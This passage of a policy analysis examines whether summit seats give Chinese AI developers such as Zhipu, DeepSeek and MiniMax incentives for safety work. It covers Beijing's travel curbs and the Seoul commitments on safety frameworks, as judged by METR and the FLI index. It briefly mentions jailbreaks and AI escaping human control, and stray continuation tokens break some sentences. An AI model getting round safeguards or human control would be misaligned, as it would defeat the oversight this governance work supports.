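At a summit, a policy manager from a Chinese developer might meet an evaluator from a foreign AI safety institute, and the two could call each other the next time one of the company's models causes alarm. For a company that sells to governments, a similar conversation could lead to a contract. Indonesia, Singapore, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, all target markets for Zhipu, sent delegations to Bletchley.

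The Bletchley testing agreement is the clearest case of summit access leading to something lasting. No Chinese company was part of it, so it shows what American and European companies could get from a summit, but not whether Chinese companies could get the same.

There is better evidence of contact before a summit. According to Singer, the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies ahead of the meeting, once they realised how much the pledge needed support from the second-largest AI power. Zhipu was evidently not the only Chinese company they asked, which the list of signatories doesn't show. Singer adds that the others did not necessarily stay away for lack of interest, but he doesn't name them or say why they did not sign.

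In this instance the foreign organisers sought access to the companies. A Chinese developer with a strong model may not need to accept a seat to talk to foreign governments, because they will approach it. The organisers may have started with people they had met at Bletchley. If so, the Bletchley seats did bring Alibaba and Tencent some access.

The value of a seat depends on which government the company wants to reach. A seat adds little for Zhipu in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, where it already has its own ways to reach governments. OpenAI lists Zhipu's joint innovation centres and an alliance to build national language models with governments there, and describes them all as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links.

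A Chinese developer has fewer other ways to meet officials in London, Paris or Bern. Western ministries have security concerns about inviting one to a private meeting, particularly if it is on the Entity List, and a multilateral summit gives both sides an excuse to meet. A seat might be worth quite a lot for reaching these governments, although mainly to hear about new rules and argue against restrictions, because they are unlikely to become large customers.

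It is unclear whether any working relationship between a Chinese company and a foreign ministry or safety institute began at a summit. The participants might not publicize one, since an official might expect criticism for dealing with a sanctioned company, and the company might not want to look too close to a foreign government. The public record could therefore be incomplete, but that is not evidence that such relationships exist.

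Officials also gain from such contacts. A safety institute that can reach the right engineer at a Chinese developer can better deal with a dangerous model. A host that refused a seat to a company with poor safety practices would lose some of this access, possibly to the company it most needed to learn about.

### A say in the agenda

States negotiate the summit declarations, so a company has no vote on the text and usually isn't in the room when officials settle it. It can lobby its own government beforehand whether or not it has a seat.

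Companies have more influence over the pledges they sign themselves. A host that wants sixteen companies to sign has to find wording that all their legal departments will accept, and any company can ask for a change before signing. Zhipu may have been in a good position to ask for changes because it was the only Chinese signatory in May 2024.

It is unknown whether Zhipu used this leverage. The final text, as archived by AGORA, lists Zhipu only as one of the organisations that agreed to the commitments, and does not record who proposed each clause. Some clauses would suit a Chinese company. One, for example, names a company's home government among the trusted actors that may see unpublished details, but it would suit an American company just as well, so it isn't evidence of Zhipu's influence.

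Industry sessions and the press interviews around them are another opportunity. In the Reuters story on the Seoul summit, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that the discussion had moved from doomsday scenarios to "practical concerns" such as the use of AI in medicine and finance. He also said that companies wanted rules that were clear enough to guide investment and did not entrench the largest technology firms. Cohere signed the commitments and also got a chance to tell a worldwide audience what the summit should be about. A smaller Chinese developer might well have agreed with Gomez on both points.

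The better documented influence runs from Seoul to China. Singer compared the AIIA commitments of December 2024 with the Seoul text and found strong similarities, including some identical language. He concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. Both texts include red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for safety.

The differences suggest what Chinese participants might have asked for in Seoul. The AIIA commitments say more about the security of data and critical infrastructure, and include a line on safety measures for open-source projects, where Chinese developers are strong. The Seoul commitments focus on red lines for severe risks. Singer suggests that Beijing might have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy. If Chinese companies had drafted more of the Seoul text, it might have covered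 open models better and severe risks less firmly, which would have been a mixed result for safety.

A Chinese company that wants to shape rules would probably also achieve more through the domestic alliance, the AIIA, than through summits. The AIIA works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups produced recommendations and a voluntary industry pledge that, according to Singer, became the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. No summit pledge has a comparable record. Officials led those working groups, so it is unclear how much of the content came from companies, but a company that influenced the wording could expect it to matter in its largest market. OpenAI reports that Zhipu actively helps set national technical standards for AI.

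### What the company gains and what Beijing gains

The Chinese government gets some of the benefits of a seat. At the Seoul summit, it stayed out of the leaders' virtual session on the day Zhipu signed. It still got some credit for being constructive, while Zhipu took on the obligations.

Chinese coverage of the Security Council invitation shows a similar division. The Global Times article on DeepSeek and Moonshot soon turned to China's commitment to global AI governance, the safety framework that Chinese authorities had published nine days earlier, and the right of developing countries to benefit from AI. It quoted two Chinese experts and a foreign ministry spokesperson but nobody from either company, and it included almost nothing about what DeepSeek or Moonshot does to make its models safe.

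This coverage may still have been useful to the companies, since a developer that makes the country look good can hope for political goodwill and government contracts. Zhipu's chairman has encouraged this association with the country, and OpenAI quotes him as hoping to "contribute China's AI power to the world". The association can also hurt a company abroad. Zhipu's closeness to the state probably helped it with customers at home, but it made the American accusations about military work easier to believe.

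Other gains go more clearly to either the company or the Chinese government. Zhipu's shareholders benefit from a higher share price, and its staff keep any contacts they make at a summit. If foreign governments adopt Chinese systems, Zhipu earns the revenue, and Beijing gains wider influence as those countries come to depend on Chinese technology and standards. OpenAI argues that this influence is the purpose of the effort, but it openly wants American systems to win and would say much the same about any Chinese competitor.

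Keeping the Seoul commitments costs the company money and may give its competitors useful information, and Beijing bears none of this burden unless it chooses to compensate the company. A host that offers a seat in return for safety work is therefore asking the company to do the work alone but share the reward with its government. Beijing could press or pay its companies to accept, but it has little reason to while it can get flattering headlines from an invitation that no company appears to have accepted.

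## Do Chinese companies want these seats, and who decides whether they go?

The offer of a seat can change a company's conduct only if the company wants the seat and is free to take it, and neither is certain in China. The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. Beijing now reportedly decides whether some of the country's best-known AI executives may go abroad.

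### Why so few signed in Seoul

Singer, who reported those approaches, does not say directly why the other companies held back, but his account of the AIIA commitments suggests an explanation. He argues that governance ideas gain legitimacy in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots, so the government often launches its own version before joining a foreign one. For example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. Chinese companies also have more explicit ties to government than Western companies, and their joint initiatives usually follow official priorities. In the spring of 2024, a Chinese developer considering the Seoul text had no domestic equivalent to point to, and perhaps no signal from the industry ministry that signing would be welcome.

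The AIIA commitments provided both in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, and by Singer's count sixteen of them had not signed in Seoul. If the lack of official cover had been the main obstacle, many Chinese companies would probably have signed the Seoul text soon afterwards. Singer hoped they would do so in time for the Paris summit.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed ten days after his article appeared, which fits the order of events he described. But no other companies did, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Zhipu had already signed in May 2024, without a domestic version to give it official cover. Such cover may have made signing easier, but Zhipu didn't need it, and it wasn't enough to get most of the others to sign.

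The promises themselves may have mattered more, particularly the red lines for severe risks. Singer links Beijing's possible unease about them to its wish to show that it had moved on from its COVID-era crackdown on technology companies. Still, three start-ups accepted the red lines, and there is no public sign that Beijing punished them. Smaller developers may have thought that appearing on a list with Google was worth an awkward promise, while Alibaba and Tencent had less to gain from the publicity.

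Without knowing which companies the organisers approached and how each replied, we can't tell a company that wanted to sign but could not from one that never cared.

### Little to say about losing control

Some Chinese executives may not want to talk about loss of control, the summits' original subject. The heads of the leading developers rarely mention it in public, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, and a speaking slot is less appealing to someone who would rather avoid the topic.

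Executives who are silent in public may still worry in private, so accounts from people who have met them are useful. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). Alvin Wang Graylin found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

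His co-author Paul Triolo was more positive and believed Chinese thinking about AI safety had developed a great deal within a year. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most of Triolo's examples come from research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, while Graylin's account describes commercial developers more directly. A summit host would mainly want promises from the commercial developers.

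Several people told Graylin that American restrictions on chips make safety worse, because a lab that is short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying this, but testing does use computing power, so the same safety promise may well be a greater burden on a Chinese company than on an American one.

The request Graylin heard most often was for the United States to take Chinese companies off the lists it uses to sanction them, restrict exports to them or label them a risk. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, think they do not belong on such lists and are lobbying to get off them. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the next two summit hosts, cannot remove companies from these American lists. A seat in Geneva might give Alibaba another chance to make its case to American officials, but that is a small gain compared with what it wants.

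Some kinds of safety work drew more interest. Several people raised, without prompting, the idea of an international standard for evaluating AI safety, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin also expects a better reception for proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks than for proposals about loss of control. If he is right, a session on testing models for misuse would attract more Chinese companies than one on AI escaping human control.

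### Who needs permission to travel

An executive who wants to attend may not be free to go. At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Reuters' summary of the story, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials discouraged executives in AI and robotics from visiting the US or its allies unless absolutely necessary. Anyone who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met.

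The authorities reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that a foreign government would detain one of them as a bargaining chip. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, which draws on the same Journal story, adds that the guidance was not an outright ban. Officials had issued it in technology hubs including Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based.

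*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that by May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). It is unclear how many people these restrictions cover.

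All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The strongest evidence of official control is a published regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, which took effect on 15 September 2026. According to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the regulation lets the authorities bar people from leaving China if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on importing and exporting technology. They can also bar people who engage in illegal activities abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return.

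Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and change them easily. That might reasonably worry an executive deciding how much to tell a foreign safety institute about an unreleased model. Graylin and colleagues also note press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. If Beijing adopts such limits, a Chinese company might be unable to let a foreign institute test its model before release, even if it wanted the seat.

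The 2025 guidance about the US and its allies might not have covered a trip to Geneva, because Switzerland has no military alliance with the United States. The approval requirement reported in 2026 applies to overseas travel in general, so it would cover Geneva.

### Did Beijing keep DeepSeek's founder at home?

As the Paris summit opened, Macau Daily Times reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had an invitation but that it was unclear whether he would attend. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he had declined, which does not establish that officials stopped him from going.

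The Asia Business Daily's summary of the Journal's story presents Liang's refusal as a result of the travel guidance, but Timsina's summary reports the two without linking them. According to Timsina, the founder who cancelled a trip on Beijing's instructions was from another major Chinese AI start-up and had planned to visit the United States in 2024.

France is a US ally, so the guidance would have covered a trip to Paris if officials had issued it by then. But even without the guidance, Liang might well have declined a summit with nearly 1,000 guests three weeks after becoming famous. He had kept an extremely low profile until he spoke at a meeting with China's premier on 20 January 2025, and had given only two media interviews in the previous two years, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*.

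The evidence about New York is similar. By September 2026, DeepSeek staff reportedly needed approval to travel, and Reuters' source said Liang did not plan to attend the Security Council meeting. Nobody has reported that officials refused him permission. Official pressure is a plausible explanation in both cases, perhaps more so for New York, but it is still an inference.

A company can also fill some seats without sending its founder abroad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke to the Security Council by video, and companies have signed the Seoul commitments between summits. A policy manager may be free to travel when the founder is not. But the restrictions most affect founders and top researchers, the people a host most wants on stage. Closed sessions are also less valuable if the other participants expect a Chinese guest to report the conversation to the authorities.

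### "Cold War playbook"

An executive who gets permission to attend still has to decide what to say. In September 2026 several leaders of the AI industry called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most powerful systems. Chinese state media said the idea came from a "Cold War playbook" and was meant to preserve American dominance and exclude Beijing from AI governance, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times.

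Reuters attributed this language to the media, not the foreign ministry. The suspicion behind it is understandable, because in May 2026 Anthropic had published an article calling on the United States to slow China's AI development. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cited that article and described the debate in Washington as being about keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up.

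On 9 September, China's commerce ministry rejected American claims that Chinese companies were distilling US models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless and saw them as further proof that the United States wanted a monopoly on computing power. Someone in Beijing who had followed these arguments could easily see a call for everyone to slow down as another attempt to hold China back.

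China's government does not object to AI safety as such. On 14 September it released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks, Zhang reported in the Global Times. Its ambassador told the Security Council on 23 September that the world needed stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. The next day President Xi Jinping said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

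*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more statements of this kind, including the foreign ministry's support in 2023 for discussing an international institution to govern AI within the UN framework. Its publisher, MIRI, is an American research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. MIRI was looking for encouraging signs, and such statements are easy to make, but a Chinese executive could probably repeat any of them abroad without getting into trouble.

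A slowdown is much harder to endorse. A Chinese founder who supported one in Geneva would be siding with American competitors against his own country's state media. If he dismissed the danger, he would be at odds with Xi. Saying nothing avoids both problems, which may explain some of the silence Reuters noticed. It may also be that the founders don't believe AI will escape control.

DeepSeek has already found that candid remarks can cause trouble. In July 2026, comments that Liang had reportedly made in private meetings with investors spread widely on Chinese social media. The comments were about the company's dependence on Nvidia's chips and China's lag behind the United States, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round*. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that days later the company told prospective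 investors it was suspending its fundraising round. The timing suggests a connection but does not show that officials intervened. Even so, other founders will have noticed, and a speech at a summit is far more public than a meeting with investors.

### Which companies could a seat influence?

Large platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent probably need an invitation least. They are already well known, and a seat would not get them off American lists. Both attended Bletchley, so they are willing to come when a host asks for nothing in return. They might publish a document or send someone more senior to keep a place, but neither seems likely to delay an important model for one.

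DeepSeek is an even less likely prospect. Foreign opinion clearly mattered to Liang in 2025. He was wary of government-linked investors because he thought a connection to Beijing would make it harder for DeepSeek's models to win users worldwide, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*.

By July 2026, however, DeepSeek was partly state-owned and had no conventional business model, according to Graylin and colleagues. Its valuation depended on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support. It therefore had much more to lose by annoying the Chinese government than by declining an invitation from the Swiss government. It would probably adopt a safety practice if the Chinese government wanted it to, but the summit seat would not be the reason.

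The best candidates for these seats are start-ups that need foreign customers. Graylin found that Chinese labs earn little at home from text models and general assistants, so foreign demand has become their source of growth. He also reports that companies planning to expand abroad often resist selling shares to central and local governments, because state ownership can hurt them in foreign markets. This resistance is better evidence that they care about their reputation abroad than anything an executive might say at a summit, because they are resisting an investor to protect it.

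Zhipu fits this description imperfectly because it has taken a lot of state-backed money, but it is listed in Hong Kong and is looking for customers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Zhipu and MiniMax have signed the Seoul commitments, so a host could use a seat to encourage them to keep their promises, for instance by publishing a better safety framework or more of their test results.

Moonshot is probably the best candidate for a new signature. It has a capable open model to sell abroad and has not signed, though it allegedly trains on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia and might not welcome questions from foreign officials. A seat is likely to influence all three companies only modestly, and only on safety work that Beijing supports or at least tolerates. That work would probably include testing for misuse, but it would not include a promise to slow down.

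## Have the Chinese signatories kept their commitments?

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all failed to publish a safety framework by the deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. By its own account, Zhipu still had not published one in June 2026. MiniMax and 01.AI had apparently not published one either when an outside commentary last covered them in 2025. But signatories from other countries also missed the deadline, and some leading American companies have since weakened the frameworks they published.

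Most of the Seoul commitments are hard to check from outside. Only Zhipu's staff know whether the company assessed a model's risks during training or whether its safety team has enough money. Publishing a framework is the easiest commitment to check because anyone can look for the document.

### Three missed deadlines

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list of companies' safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Soon after the Paris summit, the list covered 20 companies. Eleven had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft. Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. The other seven had published nothing: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, Inflection AI, NVIDIA and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

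Later in 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claimed that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, but it gave no evidence for individual companies. The best source for checking the claim is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index covers Zhipu, but not MiniMax or 01.AI.

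| Company | Duty | Evidence | Latest date checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Publish a framework by 10 February 2025, almost nine months after signing | METR found none after Paris; Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had published none | 3 June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Publish a framework by 10 February 2025, three days after signing | METR found none after Paris; AI Frontiers wrote that no Chinese signatory had complied | 2025, after July |
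| 01.AI | Publish a framework by 10 February 2025, three days after signing | Same as for MiniMax | 2025, after July |

The verdict on Zhipu is fairly secure. For the other two companies, the verdict is secure on whether they met the Paris deadline but weaker for the period after it, and either may have published something since.

MiniMax and 01.AI evidently had no framework ready when they signed, so they presumably didn't expect anyone to hold them to the deadline. Zhipu had much longer to publish one, and ten of the first 16 signatories did so in the same time. Those ten included Cohere, Naver and G42, which are not among the leading developers, so Zhipu can't easily blame its size.

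Zhipu's other possible excuse, that its models are not advanced enough to be covered, has become weaker. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out in June 2026. CAISI found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

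### Zhipu's two different answers

The previous edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), seems to contradict this verdict. It drew on evidence up to 8 November 2025, and one of its indicators covers whether each company signed the Seoul commitments and how far its framework has progressed. The entry for Zhipu lists a published framework with implementation in progress. If that was correct, AI Frontiers' account of Zhipu was either wrong or out of date.

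The entry very likely came from Zhipu itself. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey, and in 2025 Zhipu chose the answer "Published & Implementation in progress". The indicator uses almost the same wording. Yet in the same report the institute advised Zhipu to "publicize the full safety framework", which suggests that Zhipu had not yet done so.

A misunderstanding is quite possible. None of the survey's four answers described a framework that existed only inside the company, so an employee who knew of an internal document might have chosen the closest option. Deliberate deception seems less likely, because anyone could have asked Zhipu for a link.

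In the 2026 survey, Zhipu said it had not yet published an official framework, and the Future of Life Institute changed its entry to match. The simpler explanation is that Zhipu's first answer was a mistake, so AI Frontiers was probably right about the company, though Zhipu could in theory have published a framework and then withdrawn it.

Other short entries in the index also need careful reading. The 2026 edition describes Google DeepMind's framework as still in progress, although the company answered that it had fully implemented the framework.

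### What the grades measure

The Seoul indicator measures whether a company signed and published. The grades cover much more, so a low grade does not by itself show that a company broke the commitments.

For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. It used public documents, news reports, outside test results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They graded against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

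The framework matters most in the Safety Frameworks domain, where the experts look at how a company identifies, measures, treats and governs risks. The Seoul indicator is one of ten indicators in another domain, Information Sharing.

| Company | Signed in Seoul or later | Published a framework | Answered the 2026 survey | Safety Frameworks grade | Overall grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
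| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | Yes | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | F | F (0.33) |

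Zhipu got a D- for Safety Frameworks in both editions, even though only the first listed its framework as published. The experts had evidently given it little credit for a document they couldn't read. Companies without a framework gained a little from signing safety commitments, which one expert dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu and Alibaba also gained slightly from having dedicated safety teams.

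Signing the Seoul commitments made little visible difference to these grades. Alibaba had not signed but got the same Safety Frameworks grade as Zhipu, while Mistral had signed and failed. The experts also thought Zhipu's and Alibaba's ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

A company that ignores the survey loses no fixed number of points. Answering is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, and each expert decides how much it counts. Not answering probably does more damage indirectly, because the experts then have only public evidence, and the institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four companies that did not respond. Three of them failed overall. But Alibaba finished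 only a hundredth of a point behind Zhipu, so not responding does not always lower a company's score much, and xAI's fall from a D had many other causes, including reports that its chatbot had generated sexual images of minors.

Zhipu has been more cooperative here than many of its peers. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that Zhipu also answered an earlier survey when Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek had not. The Seoul commitments don't require companies to answer a nonprofit's questions, but doing so suggests that Zhipu cares somewhat about its reputation for safety abroad.

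### What Zhipu does without a framework

Some of Zhipu's answers concern other parts of the Seoul commitments. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It also claimed to have a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such policy.

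If Zhipu's answer is accurate, this is a point in its favour. But the institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and Zhipu has not published the threshold. A foreign government would not know what triggers a notification, and would probably not receive one.

Zhipu's leadership has also said more about extreme risks than that of most Chinese developers. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Of the nine companies in the index, Zhipu was the only one whose corporate leadership had signed. Signing a letter requires little of a company, however, and the experts still gave Zhipu an F for its preparations against existential risks.

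When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also planned to restrict the most sensitive features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

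This is close to what the signatories agreed to in Seoul. Zhipu assessed a severe risk, told the public about it and accepted a delay in a very competitive market. Better safeguards were needed, since CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2 would help users develop cyber exploits.

The delay also shows the effect of Zhipu having no framework. On its *GLM-5.3* page, the company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A framework would have set out beforehand which level of capability was too dangerous and what Zhipu would do if a model reached it. The company seems to have improvised its response after seeing the results.

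The fixed two-week period is a little worrying too. Under the Seoul text, a company should be ready not to deploy a model at all if the safeguards aren't good enough. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that the weights would follow two weeks after launch, after more safety evaluation. By announcing a date before finishing the tests, Zhipu gave the impression that it already expected to pass them. Zhipu may have been willing to extend the delay, and it is unclear what the tests found.

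The decision matters more for an open model than for one that stays on the company's servers. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes a warning from the summits' International AI Safety Report that developers cannot recall open weights and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Zhipu's restrictions on sensitive features may therefore not have lasted long after it released the weights.

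It is also unclear whether the Seoul commitments contributed to the delay, because companies that never signed them have taken similar steps. October 2026 headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* mention a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi model. Domestic pressure or fear of a scandal could explain all three cases.

### Late, weak and weakened frameworks elsewhere

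The Chinese companies were less likely than the others to have published frameworks. Soon after the Paris summit, all three had no published framework, compared with four of the 17 other companies on METR's list. However, two of the three had joined the commitments only days before. NVIDIA, which was also not among the first 16 signatories, had not published a framework either.

Mistral is the closest comparison with Zhipu. Both are start-ups that release open models, both signed in May 2024, and both still had no published framework in June 2026. Mistral also ignored the survey, and the experts placed it last and described it as the company most dismissive of frontier risks. So a Western signatory has behaved at least as badly as Zhipu on this measure.

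xAI published late, or at least incompletely. It had a draft around the time of the Paris summit, but the version that the Future of Life Institute assessed dates from 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline. The framework has numerical thresholds for some risks, but no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. The experts considered the thresholds effectively non-binding for that reason.

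Even the better frameworks have serious gaps. Few of their thresholds are numerical, so an outsider can't easily tell when a company has crossed one. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. Meta's framework sets no specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks, a strange omission given how severe those risks are.

The more serious complaint is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Anthropic, for instance, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. One of the experts thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still got the highest grade because the rest of it was more detailed than anyone else's.

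It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul commitments. They allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, which gives a company that revises its framework some defence. But companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain, and that promise has no exception for competition. A policy of carrying on because rivals had done so would be hard to reconcile with it.

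It is hard to say which failure is worse. A pause that depends on competitors may be worth very little. But critics could object to Anthropic's change only because they could compare the old text with the new one, and Zhipu has given outsiders no text to compare.

Legal requirements may explain part of the remaining difference between Chinese and Western companies. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks. These laws can't explain why so many Western companies had published by early 2025, but they give those companies a reason to keep their frameworks in place.

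Chinese law imposes requirements that differ from the summit commitments. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that experts praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, including labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. These rules give Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones in some areas. A company that treats safety mainly as compliance would naturally prioritise these requirements over a voluntary document for a foreign summit.

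### The AIIA commitments

The three Chinese signatories have also made promises at home. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 companies that signed first:

- AI developers: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, DeepSeek, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- Large technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, 360 and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business)
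- Telecommunications: China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company

Moonshot, one of the more capable developers, is not on this list.

The text has six commitments. Companies promise to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team and define "realistic safety risk baselines". They also promise to test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, explain what their models can and cannot do, and research the risks of new applications such as AI agents. In the introduction, they describe such commitments as "key to earning the trust of the global community", so foreign opinion was evidently one reason for making them.

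Singer found similarities between the AIIA and Seoul texts, and the AIIA's risk baselines sound like the Seoul thresholds. Unlike the Seoul text, though, the AIIA text doesn't require a company to stop if it crosses a baseline. It also doesn't require a safety framework or set deadlines, so a company that published nothing for years might still claim to be working on its commitments.

Outsiders can check a few of the promises by looking at whether a company publicly describes its safety governance, releases risk documentation with its models, and publishes safety research. The transparency promise looks poorly kept, since in 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework or clear governance structure at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Outsiders mostly cannot verify the promises to test models and protect data unless companies publish their results.

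The signatories repeated the commitments at WAIC in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, the group launched at the Paris summit. AI Frontiers described the new version as slightly longer, with a little more on international cooperation and frontier risks, and reported that DeepSeek was absent. The Future of Life Institute seems to count DeepSeek as a signatory of the July 2025 text, but AI Frontiers discusses the point directly and is probably the better source.

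Nobody appears well placed to enforce the commitments. According to AI Frontiers, the association had no dedicated staff or budget in 2025. The industry ministry backs the AIIA, but the text does not provide for inspections or penalties.

The companies have gained some international recognition anyway. Xu reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report highlighted the pledge by the 17 Chinese companies. The mention was modest, but it appeared in the summit series' own scientific report, and companies could receive it without publishing a framework.

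### Shanghai's framework belongs to Shanghai

At the same WAIC in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. AI Frontiers describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks. They also used the framework to evaluate Chinese and foreign models, with testing software from Britain's AI Safety Institute, and published the results.

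The framework is good evidence that Chinese researchers can write and apply such a document. However, neither organisation signed the Seoul commitments, and the framework does not bind Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI. Crediting those companies with it because they are also Chinese would be a mistake, just as it would be to credit Mistral with Anthropic's framework because both are Western.

If anything, Zhipu's failure to publish a plan is harder to excuse because, since July 2025, the company has had a detailed example written by researchers in China, which it could adopt without appearing to copy the Americans. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping future AI under control, but had not published it because the field was uncertain and developing quickly. That concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to every company that has published such a plan.

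Outsiders can also test Chinese models without the companies' help. Concordia AI, which runs a risk monitoring platform, announced in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Such testing can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether its developer had a plan for it.

### Has any signatory lost a seat?

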